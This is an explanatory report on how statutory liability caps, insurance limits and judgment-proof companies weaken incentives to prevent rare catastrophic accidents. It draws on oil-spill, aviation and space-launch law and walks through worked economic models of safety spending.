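# How liability caps and insurance limits affect spending on rare, severe failures

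## What limits a company's liability for an oil spill, an air crash or a failed launch

A liability cap is a legal limit on the damages a company must pay for an accident. Legislatures have capped liability in shipping, aviation, nuclear power and space launch, usually to keep an industry insurable or to help a young one grow. Insurance policies have limits too, and so does any company's ability to pay. With any of these limits, a company may be able to cause far more harm than it can be made to pay for, and so may have little financial reason to prevent or contain its worst accidents. People now raise this concern about the developers of advanced AI, but most of the evidence comes from older industries, mainly oil, aviation and space launch, which have long-standing rules and a record of accidents.

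In November 2004 the tanker *Athos I* struck an abandoned anchor in the Delaware River and spilled crude oil. According to Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, the oil drifted 115 miles downriver and affected 280 miles of shoreline in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. The cleanup cost the ship's owner, Frescati Shipping, $133 million. That was $88 million more than Frescati's liability limit under federal law, which was $45 million according to the law firm Whiteford.

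The shipowner, Frescati, paid a third of the bill, although the Coast Guard had found no negligence or violation by the crew or the pilot. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, a federal fund that draws much of its money from a tax on oil, initially covered the rest. Frescati and the government then sued Citgo, the oil company that had chartered the ship through an intermediary. The litigation lasted until 2020, when the US Supreme Court held Citgo liable under the charter contract rather than pollution law. The National Sea Grant Law Center and Whiteford both report that the Court read the contract's promise of a safe berth as a warranty, so Citgo's own diligence was no defense.

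### Strict liability, negligence and the amount of activity

Frescati owed its $45 million even though it had done nothing wrong, because US oil pollution law imposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. The main alternative is negligence, under which a company pays only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care.

The choice between these rules affects how shipowners prevent spills, as well as who wins in court. A tanker owner can reduce spills by taking more care on each voyage, with a better hull or crew, or by making fewer voyages, which economists call reducing the level of activity. Faure and Wang (2006), in *Economic Analysis of Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage*, summarize the standard result for accidents that only the injurer can influence. Both rules lead the injurer to take the efficient amount of care, which means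 spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. Only strict liability also leads to the efficient level of activity.

For example, suppose that even a careful voyage carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $100 million spill. The expected harm is $10,000 per voyage. Under strict liability the owner must count that $10,000 as a cost of sailing, and will cancel a voyage that earns less. Under negligence a careful owner owes nothing for a spill, so that voyage goes ahead and people on the coast bear the expected harm.

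Victims can also affect the damage. For example, a coastal state can protect its beaches after a spill. Faure and Wang judge that the tanker owner has much more influence, so they favor strict liability, with a defense that reduces the claims of careless victims.

Spills like the one in this example are tail risks, meaning they are very unlikely and very harmful. Liability limits matter most for tail risks because ordinary accidents seldom cost enough to reach the limit. The usual worry is that these limits create moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. The term comes from insurance, but the loss can also fall on a compensation fund, the taxpayer or the victims.

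It also matters whether the victims had a contract with the company. A cargo owner who agrees to a cap on the carrier's liability can demand a lower freight rate in return, and Faure and Wang see little wrong with a cap on those terms. The owner of a beach hotel never negotiated with the tanker's owner and got nothing in exchange for the cap. Airline passengers are closer to the cargo owner, at least formally, while people who live under a rocket's flight path are in the hotel owner's position.

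### Four things that bound what a company pays

The most visible limit is a statutory cap on what the company owes. Even a company that could afford more can stop paying once it reaches the cap.

A company's assets limit what it can pay even where the law sets no cap. A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes is called judgment-proof, because victims cannot collect the full amount even if a court awards it. The owners of a corporation do not normally have to make up the difference, and a shipping group can hold each of its tankers in a separate company for this reason. When this limit starts to weaken the incentive to take care depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, Faure and Wang note, the incentive begins to weaken as soon as the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Under negligence, it weakens only when the cost of taking proper care exceeds those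 assets, and that cost is usually much smaller than the harm.

An insurance limit is the most an insurer will pay under a policy, per claim or in total. The company still owes whatever the policy leaves unpaid, so the limit does not cap its liability. If the company has few assets, though, victims may be able to collect little beyond the insurance payout.

The last limit is an indemnity, a promise by one party, often a government, to pay claims made against another. It can protect the company as fully as a cap does but leave victims much better off.

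These bounds interact. For example, a company with $30 million in assets and a $50 million liability policy might cause $400 million of harm.

- With no cap and no indemnity, the victims collect $80 million. The insurer pays $50 million and the company loses its entire $30 million.
- With a statutory cap of $75 million, the victims collect $75 million. The insurer again pays $50 million and the company pays $25 million.
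- With a government indemnity for everything above the insurance, the victims collect the full $400 million. The insurer pays $50 million, the government pays $350 million and the company pays nothing from its own funds.

A company's effective limit is the most that anyone can in practice make it pay, whichever bound sets the figure. If the insurance counts as part of the company's means, the effective limit is $80 million in the first case, $75 million in the second and $50 million in the third. Victims do best in the case where the company pays least, so how well a regime compensates victims is a poor guide to how much the company itself stands to lose.

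### Oil spills

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. The Act makes the "responsible party", normally the owner or operator of the ship or facility, strictly liable for the costs of removing the oil and for damages, which cover other losses such as harm to property, livelihoods and natural resources. The limits on this liability are in the U.S. Code's *Navigation and Navigable Waters* title and vary with the source of the oil.

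A tanker's liability limit depends on its size. The 1990 limit was $1,200 per gross ton (a measure of a ship's internal volume), with a minimum of $10 million for ships above 3,000 gross tons and $2 million for smaller ones. At that rate, a ship with a $45 million limit like Frescati's would be roughly 37,500 gross tons. In 2006 Congress raised the rate to $3,000 per ton for single-hulled tankers and $1,900 for others, with minimums of $22 million and $16 million for the larger ships. The limit for a tanker of the same size would then have been about $113 million with a single hull or $71 million with a double one. The limit covers removal costs and damages together, so an expensive cleanup can use it up before anyone receives compensation for lost income.

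For an offshore facility such as an oil well, the responsible party pays all removal costs, without limit, plus damages of up to $75 million. For onshore facilities and deepwater ports, a single limit of $350 million covers both removal costs and damages. If a mobile drilling rig spills oil on or above the water's surface, the law treats it first as a tanker, then as an offshore facility for any costs beyond the tanker limit.

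The statute requires the president to adjust the limits at least every three years for significant increases in consumer prices, but the offshore limit stayed at $75 million for more than two decades. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which administers offshore leases, raised it to about $134 million in 2014 and about $168 million in 2023. The 2023 limit is worth roughly what $75 million was worth in 1990. The Coast Guard adjusts the limits for ships, and in 2023 it set the rate for larger double-hulled tankers at $2,500 per gross ton.

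A responsible party loses its liability limit if the spill resulted from gross negligence (carelessness far below the ordinary standard), willful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety, construction or operating regulation. Even a violation that wasn't reckless removes the limit, and the conduct of employees, agents and most contractors counts as well as the company's own. A company also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill, refuses reasonable cooperation with the cleanup or disobeys certain official orders without good cause.

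These exceptions are broad. Serious accidents in a heavily regulated industry often involve a breach of some rule, so a company deciding how much to spend on safety cannot be sure that its cap would apply to the accident it is trying to prevent. States may also impose liability on top of the federal amount. A company may also waive its cap, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010.

When the limit does hold, a company that has spent more than its limit on a cleanup can ask the trust fund for the difference, as Frescati did. The government can then try to recover the money from anyone else at fault. Congress has raised the cap on the fund's spending per incident to $1.5 billion, including up to $750 million for damage to natural resources, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*.

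Most other seafaring countries follow international conventions that the United States never joined. Faure and Wang (2008), in *Financial caps for oil pollution damage*, trace the conventions to a diplomatic conference in 1969, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* had spilled its cargo off the coast of England. The delegates could not agree on who should be liable or whether liability should be strict. The British delegation proposed that the shipowner accept strict liability in return for a cap at an amount the insurance market could cover. A second convention, in 1971, created a fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, to pay compensation above the owner's cap.

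Unlike the American system, the conventions channel liability to the shipowner, which shields most other parties from suit. They require the owner to carry insurance, and their cap is much harder to break than the American one. Under the 1992 version, the owner loses the cap only by personally causing the damage, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result, so breaching a safety regulation is not enough.

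Governments have raised the amounts repeatedly, usually after a spill showed they were too low. At 2007 exchange rates, the most an owner could owe was $21 million under the 1969 convention, $90 million under the 1992 version and $136 million after an amendment in 2000. For a 37,500-ton tanker, the amended formula gives about $38 million, roughly half of what the 2006 American rates required from a double-hulled ship of that size. The total available from the owner and the funds rose from $91 million to $307 million. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, a supplementary fund raised the total to $1.13 billion in the countries that joined it.

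Before that increase, the money had often run out. Faure and Wang compare estimates of the damage from seven spills between 1980 and 2002 with the compensation available for each, and the damage was larger every time. The gap was small for the *Braer*, which spilled its oil off Shetland in 1993, with $86.9 million available against $89.2 million of damage. The *Erika* caused an estimated $450 million of damage off Brittany in 1999, and the *Prestige* $877 million, but only about $200 million was available for each. People and governments on the coast bore a large part of the rest.

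### Air crashes

International air law originally capped airlines' liability for passengers' deaths and injuries, but it no longer does. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 set the limit at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, worth about $8,300 for much of the following decades. A passenger could recover more by proving willful misconduct. In 1966 airlines serving the United States agreed to a limit of $75,000 on those routes.

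The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced this system in the countries that have ratified it. The airline is strictly liable for each passenger's claim up to a threshold. Above the threshold, it is still liable for the full loss unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else alone was at fault. The airline therefore bears the burden of proof, which would fall on the passenger in an ordinary negligence case.

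The convention states the threshold in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on several major currencies. The threshold began at 100,000 SDRs and has been 151,880 since December 28, 2024, according to *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024), published by ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. ICAO's *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) gives the new figure as about $202,500.

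People often call this figure a liability limit, as do the agency's own documents. The model ticket notice from the airlines' trade association, IATA (2024), is more precise in stating that there are "no financial limits" for death or bodily injury. If a crash kills 200 passengers, the airline owes up to about $40 million regardless of fault. Beyond that, it may owe several times as much, or nothing more if it can prove that it took proper care. True caps still apply to smaller matters such as delay, for which compensation is limited to 6,303 SDRs per passenger, and baggage, for which Deneys, a South African law firm, gives the current limit as 1,519 SDRs.

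Neither convention covers people on the ground, whose claims against the airline usually depend on national law. The conventions also don't set the liability of the aircraft's manufacturer. Families often sue the manufacturer as well, and in the United States a 1994 statute limits some of those suits.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that are not in scheduled passenger service, mostly small private planes. Eighteen years after such an aircraft is first delivered, accident victims can no longer sue its manufacturer over a defect. A new part has its own 18-year period, which starts when it is installed. The bar does not protect a manufacturer that knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a safety problem. It also does not apply to victims who were not aboard, to patients traveling for medical treatment or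 to claims under a written warranty.

The Act therefore limits how long a manufacturer can be sued but doesn't cap damages. The manufacturer may face a verdict of any size for an accident in year 17 but will usually owe nothing for one caused by the same defect in year 19, though the pilot, the owner and the mechanic can still be sued. Economists have since used this cutoff to study what happened to accidents when manufacturers' liability ended.

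### Space launches

Unlike a tanker or airliner accident, a private company's rocket accident can leave a government owing money. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object into space is liable for the damage the object does to other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) cites those duties as part of the reason Congress set up a three-layer system in 1988 for sharing the risk with industry.

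The bottom layer is insurance. Before a licensed launch, the company must insure itself, or show that it can pay, up to the maximum probable loss, which is the FAA's estimate of the largest loss that the launch can reasonably be expected to cause to third parties and government property. This estimate is not meant to cover the worst conceivable accident. The U.S. Code's *Liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements* section caps the requirement at $500 million for third-party claims and $100 million for government property, or less if the world market does not offer that much insurance at a reasonable cost.

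The policy must cover the launch company, its contractors, its customers and the government. These parties also sign mutual waivers, agreeing to bear their own losses. An owner whose satellite burns up on the launch pad generally cannot sue the launch company, so third-party claims come mainly from people with no part in the launch.

The government's indemnity covers successful third-party claims of up to $1.5 billion, in 1989 dollars, beyond the required insurance. The Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress, put the inflation-adjusted ceiling at $3.1 billion in 2017. The government will not pay for harm that results from the launch company's willful misconduct. The indemnity still applies if the company was grossly negligent, whereas an oil company would lose its liability cap for gross negligence.

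The eCFR regulation *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims* provides for the government to pay from the first dollar when a claim falls under a standard exclusion in the insurance policy and cover for the excluded risk is not available at reasonable rates. The same applies to claims that arrive after the required period of insurance has ended.

The indemnity is not funded in advance, so the government can pay only if Congress has appropriated the money or passes a law to provide it. If a court decision indicates that claims may exceed the insurance, the president has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Senate must then consider the plan under a fast-track procedure, but Congress could still reject it. The government will very likely pay, but a launch company can't be certain of this because payment depends on a political decision after a disaster.

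The promise also applies only to licenses for which the FAA receives a complete application by September 30, 2028, according to the current text of the law in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*. The previous deadline was September 2025. Congress moved the date nine times between 1999 and 2024, so companies have some reason to expect another extension.

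The launch company is liable for losses above the government's layer of coverage. Under eCFR rules, buying the required insurance does not relieve a licensee of "ultimate responsibility" for losses to the United States, apart from the band that the indemnity covers and a few other exceptions. Suppose the FAA requires $100 million of insurance, the government's layer is $3.1 billion and a rocket causes $4 billion of harm to third parties. The insurer pays the first $100 million, the government pays the next $3.1 billion if Congress agrees, and the company owes the remaining $800 million. American law sets no overall cap on a launch company's liability, so above the government's layer the limit is the company's own wealth.

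British law now guarantees operators a limit on their liability to the government. The Space Industry Act 2018 requires an operator to indemnify the UK government for claims that arise from its flights, the reverse of the American arrangement. That Act allowed but did not require the regulator to limit the obligation in each license. The Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025, which took effect on February 18, 2026, made a limit mandatory (European Spaceflight, *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*, 2026). The British state bears the international liability above that limit, with no ceiling.

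The new law changed less in practice than some reports suggested. Before the change, the law firm Hogan Lovells noted that licenses typically contained a €60 million cap, and parliamentary proceedings on the site Parallel Parliament (2024) record that government policy was to set a limit in every license. The law gave operators and their investors certainty that a later government could not quietly drop that policy. One news report, on the site ISS Tracker, described operators as having faced unlimited liability until the law changed. It gave the current cap as €60 million ($71 million), a figure that the government may revise.

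### The rules side by side

The table sets out who pays at each stage. The dollar figures for the tanker conventions use 2007 exchange rates.

| Regime | What the company owes | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| US law, tankers | Cleanup and damages up to a limit based on size: $2,500 per gross ton for larger double-hulled ships since 2023. No limit after gross negligence, willful misconduct or a federal safety violation | The federal trust fund, up to $1.5 billion per incident, then the victims |
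| US law, offshore wells | All cleanup costs, plus damages up to about $168 million since 2023 (originally $75 million). Same exceptions | The federal trust fund, up to $1.5 billion per incident, then the victims |
| International tanker conventions | Up to $136 million, depending on size. No limit after intentional or knowingly reckless damage | Funds that oil importers finance, up to a combined total of $1.13 billion where the supplementary fund applies, then the victims |
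| Montreal Convention, airline passengers | Full compensation for death or injury: strict liability up to 151,880 SDRs per passenger, then liability unless the airline disproves negligence | The passenger's family, if the airline proves it was not negligent |
| US General Aviation Revitalization Act, makers of small aircraft | No limit on the amount for 18 years, then usually nothing | The victims, or others at fault such as the pilot or mechanic |
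| US law, space launch | Insurance up to the maximum probable loss, at most $500 million for third-party claims, and everything above the government's layer | The government, for up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars above the insurance, if Congress provides the money |
| UK law, space launch | An indemnity to the government up to the limit in the license, currently €60 million | The UK government |

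## Economic models of safety spending under a liability limit

Under most of these rules, a bad enough accident would cost the company responsible much less than it cost everyone else. Economists have modeled how much such a company would spend on safety if it cared only about its own costs. The standard model comes from two papers. Summers (1983), in *Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, considered injurers who are indifferent to risk and have no insurance. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, added risk-averse injurers and the option of insurance. Insurers can restore some of the lost incentive to take care if they can monitor injurers' precautions. Both papers deal with injurers who have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause, but a statutory cap has much the same effect.

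Let x be the amount a company spends on preventive measures, p(x) the probability of an accident and h the harm if one happens. More spending makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The total cost to society is the expected harm plus the cost of prevention:

p(x)h + x

The efficient level of spending is the x that minimizes this sum. A strictly liable company with no liability limit chooses that amount because its own costs are the same as society's.

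Now suppose the company's effective limit is t, which is less than h. Its expected cost becomes:

p(x)t + x

Avoiding an accident now saves the company only t, so it stops spending on prevention sooner. Even a company that isn't reckless and knows exactly how much harm it could do may find that further prevention costs it more than it saves.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident if it takes no precautions, and spending x million dollars a year on safety reduces that chance to p(x) = 0.01e^(-x/20). Each additional $13.9 million of annual spending then halves the chance of an accident.

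With no precautions, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If x is spending on precautions in millions of dollars, the total cost to society is 100e^(-x/20) + x, which is lowest when x = 20 ln 5, or about $32 million. That spending cuts the chance of an accident to 0.2% and the expected harm to $20 million.

If the company's effective limit is $4 billion, it minimizes 40e^(-x/20) + x instead. It then spends 20 ln 2, or about $14 million, on safety. The chance of an accident is 0.5%, and the expected harm is $50 million, of which the company expects to pay $20 million.

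With a limit of $2 billion, the first dollar spent on prevention reduces the company's expected payments by only a dollar, and each later dollar reduces them by less. The company therefore spends nothing on prevention at this limit or any lower one, just as it would if it had no liability.

Shavell proves that the pattern is general: an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and above that threshold care rises with assets. The threshold depends on the formula. If the first few precautions were extremely cheap and effective, even a company with a very low limit would take them.

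Real accidents vary in size, and a liability limit affects only the part of the harm above it. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003) models this with an injurer who counts each possible harm in full up to the limit and ignores any harm above it. Suppose nine in ten accidents each cause $100 million of harm and the tenth causes $10 billion. The average harm is $1.09 billion, but a company with a $4 billion limit would pay only $490 million on average. If one precaution prevents both kinds of accident, the company undervalues it by more than half. If each kind needs a separate precaution, the company will spend the right amount on preventing the smaller accidents but too little on preventing the larger ones.

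A limit also encourages companies to take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In the worked example, the company with a $4 billion limit expects to pay about $34 million a year for prevention and damages together, so it will go ahead with a project that earns $45 million a year before those costs. The project's real cost is about $64 million a year at the company's chosen level of care, and would be $52 million even with the best precautions.

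### Preventing accidents and limiting their severity

So far we have assumed that the company can only make an accident less likely, but it may also be able to make one less harmful. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest give the example of a ship, where navigation equipment helps prevent a wreck and lifeboats save people after one. A liability limit affects these two kinds of spending very differently.

Suppose the risk of an accident is fixed at 1%, and a measure costing $20 million would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $4 billion. The measure would cut expected harm from $100 million to $40 million, so it is easily worth its price to society.

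Suppose a $20 million safety measure would reduce the harm from an accident with a 1% probability to $4 billion. A company with a $4 billion liability limit gains nothing from the measure, because its expected payment is $40 million either way. At a limit of $5 billion, the measure reduces the expected payment from $50 million to $40 million, a saving of only half the measure's cost. The company buys the measure only if its limit is at least $6 billion. In general, the limit must be at least as large as the remaining harm plus the ratio of the measure's cost to the probability of an accident, which here is $4 billion + ($20 million / 0.01).

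The company therefore buys the whole measure or none of it. Raising its liability limit from $1 billion to $5.9 billion would not change its decision. The rarer the accident, the higher the limit must be for the company to buy the measure. If the risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, the measure would still cost $20 million and save society $30 million, but the company would buy it only if the limit were at least $8 billion.

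A company with a $5 billion limit could have paid for all the harm if it had bought the safety measure. By choosing not to buy it, the company lets the potential harm exceed what it can pay, which makes it judgment-proof. Comparing a company's assets with the harm from a well-contained accident may therefore give false reassurance.

Companies usually choose measures that prevent accidents together with measures that limit their severity. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) shows that a company with a liability limit may then drop the severity-limiting measures entirely and spend more than the efficient amount on prevention.

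The worked example can show how this happens if the measure that limits the accident's severity costs only $10 million and still reduces the harm to $4 billion. The measure has to be cheaper to be worth buying because prevention makes the accident rarer. The best plan for society is to buy it and spend another $13.9 million on prevention. The table shows what the company does at different liability limits.

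| Effective limit | Buys the severity-limiting measure? | Spending on prevention | Chance of an accident | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | No | $0 | 1% | $10 billion | $100 million |
| $3 billion | No | $8.1 million | 0.67% | $10 billion | $67 million |
| $4 billion | No | $13.9 million | 0.5% | $10 billion | $50 million |
| $6 billion | No | $22.0 million | 0.33% | $10 billion | $33 million |
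| $6.6 billion or more | Yes | $13.9 million | 0.5% | $4 billion | $20 million |

At a liability limit of $6 billion, the company spends over 50% more on prevention than it should. It skips the measure that would limit an accident's severity, so an accident would cost it $6 billion instead of $4 billion, which gives it more reason to prevent one. The company saves the price of the measure, and victims would bear most of the extra harm from an accident.

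This company has a third fewer accidents than it would under the efficient plan, but each one does two and a half times as much harm. Judging safety only by the number of accidents would still rank it first in the table.

Safety measures seldom affect only the likelihood of an accident or only its severity. A motorist who slows down is less likely to hit a pedestrian and also does less damage in a collision. For measures like this, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find that a fixed cap leads to too little spending, though not necessarily none, unless the cap is high enough, at which point spending jumps to the efficient level. They expect real behavior to be less sharply divided than in their models, partly because companies cannot fully control how severe an accident will be.

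### When safety spending reduces what victims can collect

The model so far treats the limit as a fixed sum. That is reasonable for a statutory cap, but a company whose liability is limited only by its assets pays for safety out of the same money that its victims could later claim. The economist T. R. Beard found in 1990 that this can lead a company to spend too much on prevention.

Suppose a company with assets of t spends x on prevention. If there is an accident, only t - x is left for the victims, so the company's expected cost is:

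p(x)(t - x) + x

If an accident happens, the money the company spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims, so in effect they paid for the precautions. The company bears the cost only if there is no accident, so each dollar of prevention costs it 1 - p(x) dollars on average, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest describe the other p(x) dollars as a subsidy from the victims.

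The subsidy is large only when accidents are likely. Victims cover half the cost of prevention when the risk is 50%, but only half a cent of each dollar when it is 0.5%. In the worked example, Beard's effect would lead a company with $4 billion in assets to spend about $30,000 more than the original $13.9 million. A company with slightly more than $10 billion would exceed the efficient amount by about $40,000. Shavell knew of this complication in 1986 and left it out as unimportant, which is reasonable for tail risks because the effect is so small.

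Beard's effect disappears under a statutory cap that the company can afford to pay. A company with a $4 billion cap and $50 billion in assets owes the same $4 billion however much it has spent on safety. Even when the effect applies, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that a company unable to pay for all the harm spends nothing on measures that limit severity, because they reduce its payment by less than their subsidized price.

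### How negligence changes the result

All these results assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company compares the full cost of meeting the standard of care with the cost of being careless and sometimes paying damages up to its limit. A company with limited means has a much stronger reason to be careful than under strict liability, because spending the last dollar needed to meet the standard removes its liability altogether.

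In the original example, suppose courts apply a negligence rule that requires the efficient $32.2 million of prevention. If a company with a $4 billion liability limit falls short of that standard, its cheapest option is to spend $13.9 million on prevention and expect to pay another $20 million in damages, for a total of $33.9 million. Meeting the standard costs less, so the company spends the full $32.2 million. Under strict liability, it would have spent only $13.9 million on prevention.

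The company meets the standard as long as its limit is above about $3.7 billion, which is the $10 billion harm divided by e (about 2.718). Below that limit, it ignores the standard and behaves as it would under strict liability. Ganuza and Gomez (2003) obtain the same ratio of harm to limit in an example in *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*.

A negligence rule also encourages companies to buy measures that limit severity. If the standard of care includes the $20 million measure from the first severity example, the company buys it once its liability limit reaches $2 billion, rather than $6 billion.

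Ganuza and Gomez also show that courts can sometimes get more care from a poor company by requiring less. A company with a $3 billion limit would respond to the $32.2 million standard by spending only $8.1 million, because being negligent would cost it a total of $28.1 million, less than meeting the standard. If the court required $28 million instead, the company would comply. The court would have to know roughly how much the company could pay, and poorer companies would face an easier standard than richer ones.

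Some versions of the model don't favor negligence. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money rather than effort, a judgment-proof injurer may take more care under strict liability. The advantage of negligence also depends on what a court can observe. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the field, gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't easily observe this, so the standard of care can't include it, and a negligence rule gives the driver no reason to do it.

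Some real caps combine the two rules, as American oil law does by lifting the cap after a safety violation. Suppose a company with ample assets has a $4 billion cap that holds only if it spends the efficient $32.2 million on prevention. Complying costs it about $40 million, including $8 million in expected damages. If it spends less, it loses the cap and its total cost rises to more than $52 million. It therefore spends the $32.2 million, whereas it would spend only $13.9 million if the cap always held.

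In the model, how easily a company can lose its cap may matter more than the cap's amount. The international tanker conventions have caps that are very hard to break, so they should weaken prevention more than American law does at the same dollar limit. The threat of losing the cap encourages only precautions that a regulation covers, and only if the company has assets to lose beyond the cap.

### The case for a cap

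If caps weaken the incentive to prevent disasters, a legislature needs a reason to have them. Faure and Wang cite shipping caps in the Statutes of Hamburg of 1603, long before the oil trade, and say that early caps encouraged investment in a risky business and helped countries protect their merchant fleets from foreign competition. Later defenders argued that insurers could not cover unlimited liability, or would charge so much that shipowners would go out of business or raise freight rates.

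The insurance argument is weaker than it seems because, as Faure and Wang point out, the law could limit how much insurance a company must buy without limiting what it owes. The insurer's maximum loss would then be predictable, and the company's own assets would still be at stake above that amount. They also cite a 1983 study by Smets, who estimated that making another $250 million of compensation available per oil spill would add less than 5.5 cents per ton to the cost of transport. The added cost is very small because large spills are rare and the cost is spread over all the oil that arrives safely.

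A second argument is that unlimited liability could end useful activity. Shavell (1986) describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but has expected losses of about $100,000. A rule that only companies with at least $2 million in assets may run such a plant would exclude some that were able and willing to pay for the expected harm. Shavell makes the same point about insurance requirements in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

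This is a good reason to be careful about requiring companies to hold money in advance, but a much weaker reason to cap liability, because a small company can still operate under unlimited liability even if it could not pay for the worst accidents. In the basic model, full liability stops only projects whose total cost, including the harm, exceeds their benefits. Anyone arguing for a cap therefore has to show that something else already keeps the activity below its best level. For example, the owners might be so averse to risk that they give up worthwhile projects, or the public might gain benefits that the company cannot charge for.

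*On the optimal environmental liability limit for marine oil transport* (Jin and Kite-Powell, 1999) models liability limits for foreign tankers carrying oil to the United States. In the model, shipowners decide how much oil to carry, and higher liability raises the cost of each cargo. The best limit depends on competition among the shipowners.

If shipping is competitive, unlimited liability is best, because freight rates then include the full expected cost of spills and oil buyers import less as a result. If the foreign tanker industry acts as a monopoly, it already keeps freight rates high by carrying too little oil. Liability reduces shipments further, and at some point the loss from having less oil outweighs the gain from making the industry pay for more of the damage, so a finite limit may be best. If the monopoly were American-owned, the best limit would probably be zero, because its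 profits would count as a benefit to the country.

Jin and Kite-Powell estimated the best limit for a foreign monopoly, using rough figures they present as an illustration. For each ton of oil shipped, they put the average spill damage at 85 cents and the best limit at 38 cents. That limit equals about $17,800 per ton spilled, or 45% of the average damage. It rises to 69 cents per ton shipped if the public is more averse to the risk of spills.

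They then compared the model's limit with the original limits in the 1990 Oil Pollution Act. A 300-ton spill from a large tanker could cost its owner up to $300,000 per ton, far above the model's limit. For a spill the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, the statutory limit was $3,583 per ton, about a fifth of the model's limit. A cap based on the size of the ship was therefore lower than the model's limit only in the largest spills. Owners could also lose the cap altogether, so their real exposure was higher.

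The model has a serious gap as a defense of caps because it treats the level of care as fixed, on the grounds that the 1990 Act already required double hulls. It therefore leaves out any spills that a cap might cause by weakening prevention. Jin and Kite-Powell report no significant fall in tanker supply or imports, although the tanker industry had predicted that the Act would disrupt oil supplies. They conclude that the market may be closer to competition than to monopoly, in which case their analysis supports unlimited liability.

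Another argument supports reducing damages, but not by capping them. The company with a $5 billion limit that refused to buy the $20 million severity-limiting measure would buy it if courts awarded only 70% of the harm. With the measure, it would expect to pay $28 million in damages, for a total cost of $48 million. Without it, the company would still expect to lose $50 million. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest discuss a proposal of this kind by Boyd and Ingberman, but prefer negligence, which exempts careful companies from damages and gives careless ones no discount. An ordinary cap gives no such reward, because the company pays the same amount for any harm above the cap.

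### Predictions that data could test

The models make several predictions that researchers could check against accident records or in experiments:

- A change in a liability limit should affect precautions against accidents that do more harm than the limit, and have little effect on precautions against smaller ones.
- Raising a statutory cap should change the behavior of companies that can afford to pay more. It should make no difference to a company whose assets and insurance are already below the old cap.
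- Severity-limiting measures should respond in jumps. A modest increase in a low limit may achieve nothing, and a study that finds no effect from one would not show that a larger increase would fail.
- Limits should do more damage to safety under strict liability than under negligence, and more where the cap always holds than where a safety violation removes it.
- Lower limits should attract more companies, or more activity, into dangerous work. A study that counts total accidents has to separate this from any change in the care each company takes.
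- The number of accidents and their average severity can move in opposite directions, so researchers need data on both.

Tests of these predictions also have to allow for a company's losses apart from damages. A shipowner may lose the ship, its customers and its license, and its managers may face prosecution. In his survey of liability, Shavell suggests that motorists drive carefully mainly because they fear injury or criminal charges, so the threat of a lawsuit may add little to their care. If the company in the worked example had a $4 billion liability limit and would also lose $3 billion of its own in an accident, it would spend about $25 million on prevention instead of $14 million. The larger these private losses are, the less a change in the liability limit should affect spending.

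## How insurance changes the incentive to prevent rare losses

Most companies that could cause a major accident carry liability insurance, which can raise or lower their safety spending. Once an insurer has agreed to pay, the company has less reason to avoid an accident. But the insurer now has a reason to want fewer accidents, and it can charge careless customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them.

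### How a policy weakens care, and what insurers do about it

Shavell gives the example of someone with $200,000 in assets who might owe $100,000 for an accident. Without insurance, the accident would cost them the full $100,000. A policy that covers $80,000 reduces their cost to $20,000, so ordinary moral hazard cuts their incentive to prevent the accident by four-fifths.

If a person with $200,000 in assets causes an accident and owes $1 million, they lose all their assets with or without a $500,000 insurance policy. Insurance can still weaken their incentive to take care, because paying a $30,000 premium leaves them with only $170,000 to lose.

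Insurers have several ways to counter this. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. A deductible gives the customer a strong reason to prevent frequent small losses but little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a company has a $500 million policy with a $1 million deductible, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster. Preventing the disaster saves the company an expected $1,000 a year in deductibles. Once an accident has cost $1 million, the company pays nothing more until the damage passes the policy limit, so the deductible gives it no reason to stop a $2 million accident from becoming a $400 million one.

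Insurers raise premiums after claims, a practice called experience rating, so a trucking company with dozens of collisions a year soon pays for bad driving. A company with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year will probably go decades without a claim, even if it is careless. Its insurer therefore has to assess its precautions directly, usually by inspection, and then adjust the premium or make certain precautions a condition of cover.

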